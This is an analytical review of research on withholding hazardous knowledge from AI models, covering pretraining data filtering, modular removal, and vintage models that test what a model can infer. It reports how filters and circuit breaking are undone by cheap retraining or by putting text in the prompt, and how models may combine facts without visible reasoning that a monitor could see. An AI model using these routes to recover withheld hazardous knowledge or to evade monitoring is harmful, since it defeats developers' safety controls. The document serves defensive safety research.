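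Critics answered that the programmer already knew what the search should find, since a ray tracer is easy to think of after a lifetime in three dimensions. They also doubted the last steps, because a webcam reduces the spectrum of light to three numbers per point, and an ordinary camera is not sensitive enough to pick up the fine spectral lines that led physicists towards quantum theory. The original argument is convincing about the file's format and fairly convincing about the scene's geometry, but it doesn't clearly show how to infer gravity from them.

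A more basic objection came from an engineer who works with telemetry, the stream of readings that a machine sends back about itself. Given a megabyte of such readings with no documentation, analysis might show that the same four bytes in every block of 20 change slowly. This is real structure, and it makes the file easy to compress. But the bytes could be one number or two, and they could record a temperature, a distance or a pressure. If they are a raw count from a temperature sensor, converting them to degrees requires a calibration table that exists only in the manufacturer's manual. More thought doesn't settle this, because the table isn't in the file.

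Engineers who decode unfamiliar formats usually have the software that writes them. They enter a known value, see which bytes change, and repeat. These interventions remove ambiguity about what the bytes mean, and a system that can only watch can't make them. For access restrictions, this suggests that permission to run experiments may help a system more than a great deal of extra data.

LessWrong users tested part of this dispute. *Contest: An Alien Message* (2022) presented an unexplained binary file and gave readers two weeks to describe the process that had produced it. They did so in two days, according to *Alien Message Contest Solution*. A short rule had generated the file's 2,095 numbers from three starting values. It repeatedly took two numbers x and y and wrote down xy + 1, x − y and y − x, or halved a number that had grown too large.

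The organiser took the result as some evidence for the power of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The numbers were in a standard format, and the file contained every step of the process that produced it, whereas a webcam records only a small part of a much larger process. The telemetry engineer was also disappointed by the standard format, and later posted a harder file. Solvers worked out its error-checking bits, its colour layout and the range of its artificial noise, and recovered a photograph of a bismuth crystal. They did not need a model of the crystal itself, because general-purpose compression did nearly as well as their specialised methods.

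Decoding a message can also leave its meaning open. Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded 'Alien' Signal From Mars* reports on an artist's simulated alien message, which a European spacecraft sent from Mars orbit. The pair decoded it after about a year, but people still disagree about what it means. A program described by Columbia Engineering has a similar limitation. It estimates from video how many variables are needed to describe what is moving. It estimated 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, but these counts don't identify the variables. Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, wondered whether an alien species would describe the universe with the same variables.

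### Einstein's own data

Yudkowsky and titotal both treat general relativity as something a reasoner would extract from observations. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that Einstein didn't discover it that way. He distinguishes between induction, which finds general patterns in data, deduction, which works out what follows from given premises, and abduction, which invents an explanation for something puzzling.

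In his view, induction could not have produced the theory, because almost no observations conflicted with Newton's. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A program that looked for the best fit to the data would have kept Newton's theory and added Vulcan.

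Einstein started instead by imagining a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. The physicist sees released objects "fall" to the floor together, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that the two situations are physically equivalent, and he made this a founding principle of the theory that replaced Newton's. titotal's spaceship example involves the same ambiguity, but titotal counts it as a reason why the webcam reasoner could never get to Newton's law.

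On this account Einstein needed very little new data, which supports the story's general point, but he already had a great deal of older data. Maxwell's equations summarised decades of work on electricity and magnetism, experiments had failed to find any change in the speed of light as the Earth moved, and the equality he built on had been tested with increasing precision for centuries. He also had Riemann's geometry and a friend, Marcel Grossmann, who knew how to use it. Even so, he took eight years, two of them because he and Grossmann wrongly rejected equations that were nearly right. The webcam reasoner has none of these resources except whatever mathematics it can invent.

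Zahavy thinks current language models could plausibly do the deductive part. Given Einstein's assumptions of 1915, a model might derive the theory and even catch the mistake that delayed it by two years. He argues that models can't get from experience to new assumptions because they handle words about the physical world without any experience of it, and he suggests that interactive simulations could supply that experience. His argument relies on one historical case and doesn't include a test of any model. It shows that compressing data is not enough to explain Einstein's discovery, but it leaves open whether a model trained on text can do more than compress data.

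Recent mathematics gives Zahavy some indirect support. AI systems have solved famous open problems, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that carried a $1 million prize. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* argues that these solutions are long and difficult constructions that combine known pieces in known ways, with no new concepts. If so, models can achieve a great deal without the jump. This matters for access restrictions because few harms require a new theory of physics, and many require only combining what is already known.

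### What survives, and what a trained model already has

The claim holds in a weak form. An ideal reasoner with enough mathematics could list general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, mainly because it could have done so before the first. Seeing the apple gives it no reason to prefer the theory and no way to use it. The story's broader point, that people extract only a small part of the information in what they see, is probably right, and nothing in titotal's reply contradicts it.

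Both sides of the argument consider a reasoner unlike a language model. The webcam reasoner has to find the laws of physics among all possible laws. The human writing that a language model is trained on already contains those laws, along with the experiments that support them, the units, the value of g and the mass of the Earth. titotal rightly says that no amount of intelligence can replace the work of isolating one variable at a time, but people have already done that work and written it up. titotal also acknowledges that no real system would be as constrained as the one in the thought experiment.

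The same is true of the telemetry. An engineer who has never seen the manual can't interpret the readings, but a model may have been trained on the manuals for thousands of common sensors. It would then only need to identify which sensor produced the readings, which takes far fewer bits of information than working out their meaning from nothing.

A developer who removes a conclusion from the training text but leaves its premises is therefore relying on the model not to deduce it, though Zahavy expects current models to be capable of deduction. Experiments on models trained only on old text directly test whether they can make such deductions. Restrictions are more reliable when they withhold facts that can't be inferred from other information. For example, a system can't work out from textbooks the random password an administrator chose this morning, or whether a particular laboratory's freezer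 is working. It would have to find a way to check.

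## Experiments that remove hazardous knowledge from training data

Since 2025, several teams have tested pretraining data filtering by training models from scratch without text on a chosen subject. They then measured how much knowledge of the subject the models still contained and how hard it was to add the missing knowledge.

### How a filter works

A training collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter usually starts with a step that takes little computation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removes biology that might help someone make a weapon. Its first stage checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model compiled from papers that experts had marked as relevant. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, which make up more than 90% of the collection, stay in without further checks.

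A word list can't distinguish a laboratory protocol from a leaflet about covering coughs. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A second stage can therefore pass the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. The developer sets a cut-off and removes documents that score above it. Lowering the cut-off removes more hazardous text but also more harmless biology. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

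A filter that catches 98% of relevant documents would still miss 20,000 if the collection contained a million of them. How much that matters depends on how much a model can learn from a few examples.

Developers more often leave hazardous knowledge in the training data and teach the finished model to refuse harmful requests. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it knows in place, so a clever prompt or a little more training can recover the knowledge. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, because the developer can't monitor the copies or take them back.

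Some current filters are much less specific than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit or similar material, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for later.

### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained one on all the text. For another, a strong filter deleted every document with two or more listed terms. The filter removed 8.42% of the main collection, about 35 million documents, and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training. A weaker filter used the classifier on the second collection and deleted 4.96% of it.

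The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon maker would need to know. Each question has four options, and many can be answered without the relevant knowledge. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, and three other models got 405 questions right after seeing only the options, so the team dropped those questions. It also ran a second version of the test that measures which answer the model rates as most probable, without showing it the options together.

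| | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25% on the biology questions. On the second version of the test, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they keep at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, although some of that lead may come from skill at exam questions. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weaker filter's apparent gain in general ability comes almost entirely from one reading test, so filtering probably didn't cause it.

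These scores also show that the unfiltered model did not have expert-level knowledge. The team trained it only until it passed 50% on the full test, so the filter had only a modest amount of knowledge to remove.

The team then tried to put the knowledge back. It trained the models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the kind of papers the filter had targeted, over 10,000 steps (single updates to the parameters). The filtered models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when a hazardous subject comes up. Its effect wore off quickly, even when the new training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, which taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. The tenfold resistance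 that the Singapore Consensus cites comes from this experiment.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such run at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands, but they expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP question sets and paper collections cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would probably need rarer expertise. In the blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, describes the result as tamper resistance rather than robustness and hopes it is enough against people who lack data. The protection therefore depends on the missing text remaining hard to find.

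O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false papers about the same subjects. This gave no convincing benefit, and further training on them often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough of the field's language to help them guess.

### When the missing text is in the prompt

The main weakness of filtering was that the models could still read a technical passage and use it, even though the filter had removed facts from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions produced from 1,000 abstracts from the targeted papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

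The exam probably overstates how easily a search engine could undo a filter. EleutherAI compares the open-book condition to search that always works, because the model receives the right passage and nothing misleading. The questions were also easy for a non-expert who had the abstract. A task that requires combining many papers might expose gaps in a filtered model's background knowledge, but the exam did not include one.

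Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, which filtering did not do. But no combination of defenses tested held up when a model was both retrained and given the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a person who could have a model search for hazardous text could also search for it themselves. That is a good argument when the concern is a person looking up a single fact. It is weaker when a system can read hundreds of documents and combine them faster than its user could, and it doesn't apply to concerns about what the system itself might do.

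The same weakness can be useful to a developer that runs the model on its own computers. The developer could offer everyone a filtered model and give only vetted scientists a version connected to a library of sensitive research. This requires controlling everything that reaches the model, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Hazardous material often appears inside harmless documents. Radford and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They had trained it on English web pages, but a few contained French phrases within English sentences, and the model learned basic French from them. Deleting every page with a French phrase would have prevented this, but it would also have removed a lot of good English.

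In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, which is closely related. Their classifier uses context to mark medical tokens, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the marked tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The other version also replaces each marked token with a blank. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared both versions with document filtering.

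The "slowdown" from filtering is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, it was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. If each filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, an unfiltered model would match the token-filtered one on medical text after about one hour and the document-filtered one after about 230 hours.

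Rathi and Radford also retrained the models on medical papers to measure how hard the knowledge is to restore, which the 7,000-fold slowdown does not show. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much text to catch up as a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after pretraining, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

The figure of 7,000 also seems to rest on an extrapolation. The training text in this study grows roughly in proportion to model size, so the largest model used somewhat under a thousand times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any model in the study. The evidence that filtering reduces medical ability is stronger than the evidence for the size of the reduction. In other tests that support the effect, models with token filtering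 scored around chance on two medical exams, and a language model acting as judge rated their written answers about ten times less correct. Their performance dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, the token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. This conflicts with some earlier work, which had suggested that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford think the token-removal model only had to learn to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. The document-filtered model did this badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

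When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting anything even slightly suspicious, but the models then get worse at everything else too.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, looked for a method that still works when some labels are wrong. They leave the unwanted text in the training data and control where the network stores what it learns from it. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labeled "unwanted" changes only the reserved part. That part is switched off during training on text labeled "safe", so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text without a clear label can change any part of the network. After training, the developer deletes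 the reserved part by setting it to zero.

The researchers first tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They reserved about 3% of the units in each layer for Spanish and deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. The model's Spanish improved quickly when ordinary filtering let even a few stories through, but more slowly when the model had a removable part. Once the reserved part has started to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that part too, so deleting it also removes most of what the model learned from that text. The leak into the rest of the network shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, the models' English was somewhat worse than with filtering.

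A second test used English Wikipedia, a 254-million-parameter model and a real classifier that made mistakes. For any given level of performance on other subjects, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method slowed learning of everything else by 6%. Its effect was no more durable than the broader filter's, since restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens in both cases, compared with 85 million for the biology-only filter and 13 million for a standard technique that suppresses knowledge after pretraining.

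*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops the idea by giving each sensitive subject its own module alongside a shared core. One model can then replace five separately filtered ones, and a developer could switch a module on for some users and off for others. The developer still has to guard the complete model, because a thief who copied it would get the hazardous modules too.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) aimed for durability instead, alternating ordinary training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at the unwanted subject, again medicine. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to reach the level of an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. That is a large gain from a simple change, although the model was small and the subject was harmless.

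### Models of DNA and proteins

Developers have already filtered the training data of models that could be directly relevant to biological weapons. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA sequences instead of text and left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The released model made poor predictions about these viruses, which suggested that the exclusion had worked.

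Excluding hazardous data from training gave only partial protection. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that further training quickly restored some of the missing ability. The recovery extended to close relatives of the viruses in the new training data, but much less to distant ones. One test compared the model's ranking of mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The score rose from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak agreement but much closer to the score of a protein model whose developers had excluded nothing.

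Wei and colleagues also found some relevant signal in Evo 2 before any further training. This suggests that the permitted DNA had already supplied part of what the exclusion was meant to keep out. The size of that part is unknown because there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral proteins at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and left other predictions almost unchanged. But further training the filtered models on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost ability, for less than $80 of computing time even at the largest size. A shortage of data may make it harder to restore what a filtered language model lacks, but it offers little protection here because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

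When the team removed data on only some families of viruses, the models got worse mainly at those families. The models did not readily make up for a missing family by learning from the others, which is encouraging for efforts to control access to a small amount of especially sensitive data.

### Harm that needs no special facts

Filtering has worked less well on harmful behaviour than on scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text without toxic content, and found that these models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They think this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise reports that filtering limits broad areas of knowledge better than narrower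 behaviours. Breadth seems to matter within science too, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that removing whole scientific fields gives durable protection, but removing niche topics does not.

In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained only on images that a classifier had rated safe still produced unsafe ones, 16.6% of the time in one setting. Further training on a second collection, which four automated judges had rated entirely safe, raised that rate to 25.3%. Unsafe images that the first classifier missed could explain some of the original rate. But a model may also combine harmless elements into an unsafe image, and a filter that checks training images one at a time would not prevent that.

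### Whether the results hold for stronger models

The language models in these experiments are all small and weak by the standards of 2026. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, was not competitive even with other open language models of its size. The tests also measure the risk of harm only indirectly, through how well a model predicts medical text, answers exam questions or ranks mutations. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark converts such scores for biological models into a risk of harm. A person would also need laboratory skill to act on what a model told them.

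Within this range, filtering seems to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein models of up to 3 billion parameters, and they report that the gap also widened in the 2026 work on modules, which tested language models of up to 5 billion.

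The gap in the protein study grew because the unfiltered models improved faster, but the filtered models improved too, so a wider gap does not mean a safer model. Between the smallest and largest sizes, agreement with measurements on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with one. The filtered models therefore got 36% of the benefit of scale on a subject that their developers had removed from the training data. For a developer worried about what a model can do, that gain matters more than the gap. Some of it probably came from non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones.

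The protein study also includes a partial test of whether permitted data can make up for withheld data. Maiwald and colleagues gave their largest filtered model further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Without any of the withheld data, the model recovered 63% of the performance it had lost on viral mutations, measured against the unfiltered model before any such training. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so a difference between the two remained.

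The findings differ on how model size affects the amount of retraining needed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training effort to catch up, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share. The two teams used different kinds of data, and both may be right.

None of these experiments tests a strong reasoner. A model that scores around chance on a medical exam can't show whether a better one could reconstruct medicine from biology and chemistry. Filtering may work on a small model because the model can't infer what was removed, just as deleting 391 from a text that still contains 17 and 23 hides it from a reader who can't multiply. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could become more effective with scale, then less effective if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses or from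 a few more found with a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as unknown whether such models need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from approved text in practice. Vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, test more directly what a model can work out for itself.

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would remain useful even if strong models could fill in the missing knowledge. A model trained on a hazardous fact can state it in one line, but deriving it takes a good deal of written reasoning, which gives a monitoring system much more to detect. The argument is sound for a model that runs on its developer's computers and reasons in readable text. It doesn't apply to a downloaded model, because only the user sees the reasoning, and downloaded models are where filtering has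 the fewest alternatives.

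## Experiments on what models work out for themselves

The developers of a vintage model filter its training text by date instead of by subject. If no later text slipped in and the model comes up with something discovered after the cut-off date, it must have worked that out itself. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a demanding version of this test, which was to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on such attempts, Zhang (2026) concludes that AI is still some way from such discoveries.

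### A model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie-1930, the largest vintage model they know of. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court rulings from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of training computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

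Programming is a good test for such a model, since no digital computer existed in 1930. Levine and colleagues put a few short programs in the prompt as examples and asked for a new one. The model had 100 attempts at each problem, and one correct attempt counted as a solution. Vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, though larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as a program that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. The most interesting change was to a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Asked to write the decoder, the model copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

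Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts a model could easily succeed by luck. A model that makes the right change only one time in a hundred still has a 63% chance of getting credit for the problem (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63). That is a reason to doubt that the model understood the task, but a system that succeeds this rarely can still cause harm if it can easily make many attempts and there is a way to tell which one worked.

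### Light and gravity before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it some of the observations that later led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by supposing that light carries its energy in separate packets. According to Zhang, Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, but it didn't develop this further. Most of its other answers sounded like old physics but failed to connect the phenomena.

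The remark about pulses is hard to weigh as evidence. Nineteenth-century books still discussed Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so the model may have been repeating an old idea that happened to fit. Someone also picked that answer from the rest, and a reader who knows what Einstein said will notice an answer that resembles it.

In the gravity experiment, Hla gave the model both observations and Einstein's thought experiment about the accelerating box, which Zahavy thinks models can't invent for themselves. The model still mostly failed, even with much of the hard part done for it. This result is not evidence for or against Zahavy's view, because the model was too weak to do the deduction that he expects models to manage.

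### Small models and leaking text

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, show how weak these models are. Their model, TypewriterLM, released in June 2026, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. They tested it on multiple-choice questions from school science exams, where guessing scores about 25%. They compared it with other models, including Hla's GPT-1900, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL from 2019, and Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model from 2025.

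| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, Hla's model does no better than guessing. The comparison is a bit unfair, because some school science is newer than the text the models were trained on. Still, we shouldn't expect a model that can't pass a school exam to invent quantum mechanics, and its failure to do so is hardly evidence of what a model that can do school and university physics could work out.

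Besides their size, vintage models are limited by errors in their training text, which come from the software that reads scans of old pages. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on copies that people had typed out. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A vintage model may therefore fail because it lacks knowledge, has too few parameters or learned from garbled text. Comparing it with its modern twin doesn't fully separate these causes, because the twin's text was clean.

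A larger model would help. Levine and colleagues planned one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, for the summer of 2026. They also estimated that there is enough historical text, well over a trillion tokens, to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. No larger vintage model appears to have come out by early December 2026. A model at either level would still be far behind the best current systems.

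Positive results have a different problem because later facts leak into the training data. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered for anachronisms, but old books often carry modern introductions and footnotes, and archives sometimes record the wrong date. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

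Training a model to hold a conversation is another way modern influence can leak into it. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to grade talkie's answers and to chat with it, and at one point the smaller version came out of this process writing in listicles. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule, building each training answer only from the words of a passage written before 1913 and a short list of function words like "the" and "this". A program discarded any answer that broke the rule.

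Small leaks matter because the collections are so large. If one token in 10,000 of talkie's training text came from after 1930, that would be 26 million tokens, or about 200 novels. One popular book on relativity could spoil a test of whether a model can discover relativity. A success is therefore convincing only if the testers can show that the discovery was missing from the text. A failure still counts despite leaks, because hints in the training text make the test easier than its makers intended.

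So far, work with the vintage models has mostly shown how to run the experiment, but has provided little evidence about whether a strong model could rediscover something its developers removed.

### Connecting scattered facts

Other researchers hide something in the training data of an ordinary modern model and test whether the model finds it. These experiments lack a clean cutoff date, but they can use stronger models. They are also closer to what happens when a developer filters out a hazardous subject, since the filter removes documents that state a fact outright but may leave hints to it in many others.

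Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on sentences that each gave the distance between a familiar city and a city identified only by a number. Afterwards, the model could state that the unnamed city was Paris and use this fact to answer other questions about it, although the prompt contained none of the distances and the model wrote out no reasoning.

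The distances are enough to locate the city. Its distance from Madrid places it somewhere on a circle around Madrid. Its distance from Berlin gives a second circle, which leaves the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually shows which point is correct. The new finding was that the model combined the sentences during training, without anyone asking it to. In other experiments, models trained only on single coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could sometimes write down the function connecting them.

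The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. The test also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The models had already learned where Paris was, so they only had to recognise it, not discover a new place. The fine-tuning text was almost all hints, whereas in ordinary training the hints to a hazardous fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences.

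Each of Treutlein's sentences was directly about the hidden city. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2025) found a sharper limit when it tested models on facts that form a chain. Suppose a model learns from one document that an invented person is married to Anna, and from another that Anna was born in Lima. When asked where the first person's spouse was born, models did no better than chance if they had to answer at once, but they could answer if they wrote out the intermediate step. They could also answer at once in some cases where one of the two facts was a real one they had learned in pretraining.

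This partly supports Rathi and Radford's argument that filtering helps monitors, because a model that has to derive a fact produces visible reasoning. The exception weakens the argument, because if a harm needs one unfamiliar fact and a lot of standard chemistry, the model has already learned the chemistry well and may combine the two without writing anything down. Balesni, Korbak and Evans could not establish how this ability changes with model size.

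### Orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also make good predictions from data without finding the rule that produced the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a model with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, the model predicted the paths almost perfectly, but when the researchers had it predict the forces acting on the planets, it got them wrong. The formula that best described the predicted forces didn't resemble Newton's, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

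The orbit data contained the evidence for the law, unlike the video of the falling apple. Newton proved that if a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times, then the planet's acceleration points at the Sun and decreases with the square of the distance. Someone with the orbits and enough mathematics can therefore derive the law. The model had the orbits, so missing information doesn't explain its failure.

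One explanation is that the training didn't require the model to learn a general law. Its task was to predict the next position, and an ellipse is enough for that. Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions with ellipses decades before anyone knew the law of gravitation. The experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without learning a general law, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn one when the task requires it.

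The Algorithmic Bridge also points out that the model was about 10,000 times smaller than the largest models of the time. But Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by putting the orbital data in the prompt. These models also predicted positions well but gave strange force laws, even though their training text had contained Newton's law many times. Evidently, models from 2025, at least, can know a law without noticing that it applies.

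This is only partly encouraging for access restrictions. A system that has learned a rule of thumb but not the underlying law may fail in unfamiliar conditions, but in familiar ones the rule of thumb may be enough to cause harm.

### Discoveries in disguise

If a model explains a historical discovery correctly, it may be remembering the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026), a paper on automated discovery, includes a small experiment meant to separate memory from judgement. An open-weight model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the existing theory.

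Three of the five cases came from history. In the 1990s, distant exploding stars looked dimmer than expected, either because the universe's expansion is speeding up or because grey dust blocks some of their light. Einstein and Lorentz had similar equations for moving bodies, but only Lorentz kept the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. A strange pattern in an alloy came either from a new kind of ordered solid, the quasicrystal, or from ordinary crystals grown together. The researchers invented the other two. Guessing would score 50%. The model saw each case 12 times with the real names, 12 with every name replaced, and 12 with the names replaced and the statistics removed.

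| Case | Named | Renamed | Renamed, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating expansion or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or the aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or grown-together crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model still did well on relativity after the variables were renamed because the formula contains (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable under any variable names. Without relativity, the score on the renamed versions falls from 48% to 35% (17 of 48 correct). The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling the answers rather than judging them.

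The invented cases don't fit this explanation well. The model can't have read about them, yet its score on them fell the most when the names were removed, from 83% to 25%. Names like "mass" or "dust" can identify a famous episode, but they also bring in everything the model knows about those things. A person would also struggle to judge a physical theory written entirely in made-up words. So the drop probably comes partly from losing cues to remembered episodes and partly from losing the meaning of the words, and five cases are too few to tell how much each contributes. The 60 trials in each column repeat the same five questions, so the result is less certain than it looks.

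*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also tested whether a model could propose what was missing from an incomplete description. The gap between the description and the data followed the curve 0.4 sin 3x. The model suggested sin πx, sin 2πx and sin 3.7x, among others, but never sin 3x. It found the right family of curves but not the right frequency, which a program that tried different frequencies would have found quickly. A model with access to such a program might have done much better, so tests without tools may underestimate what models can do with them.

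### Problems that state everything needed

The record is very different in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts included proof code that a computer can check.

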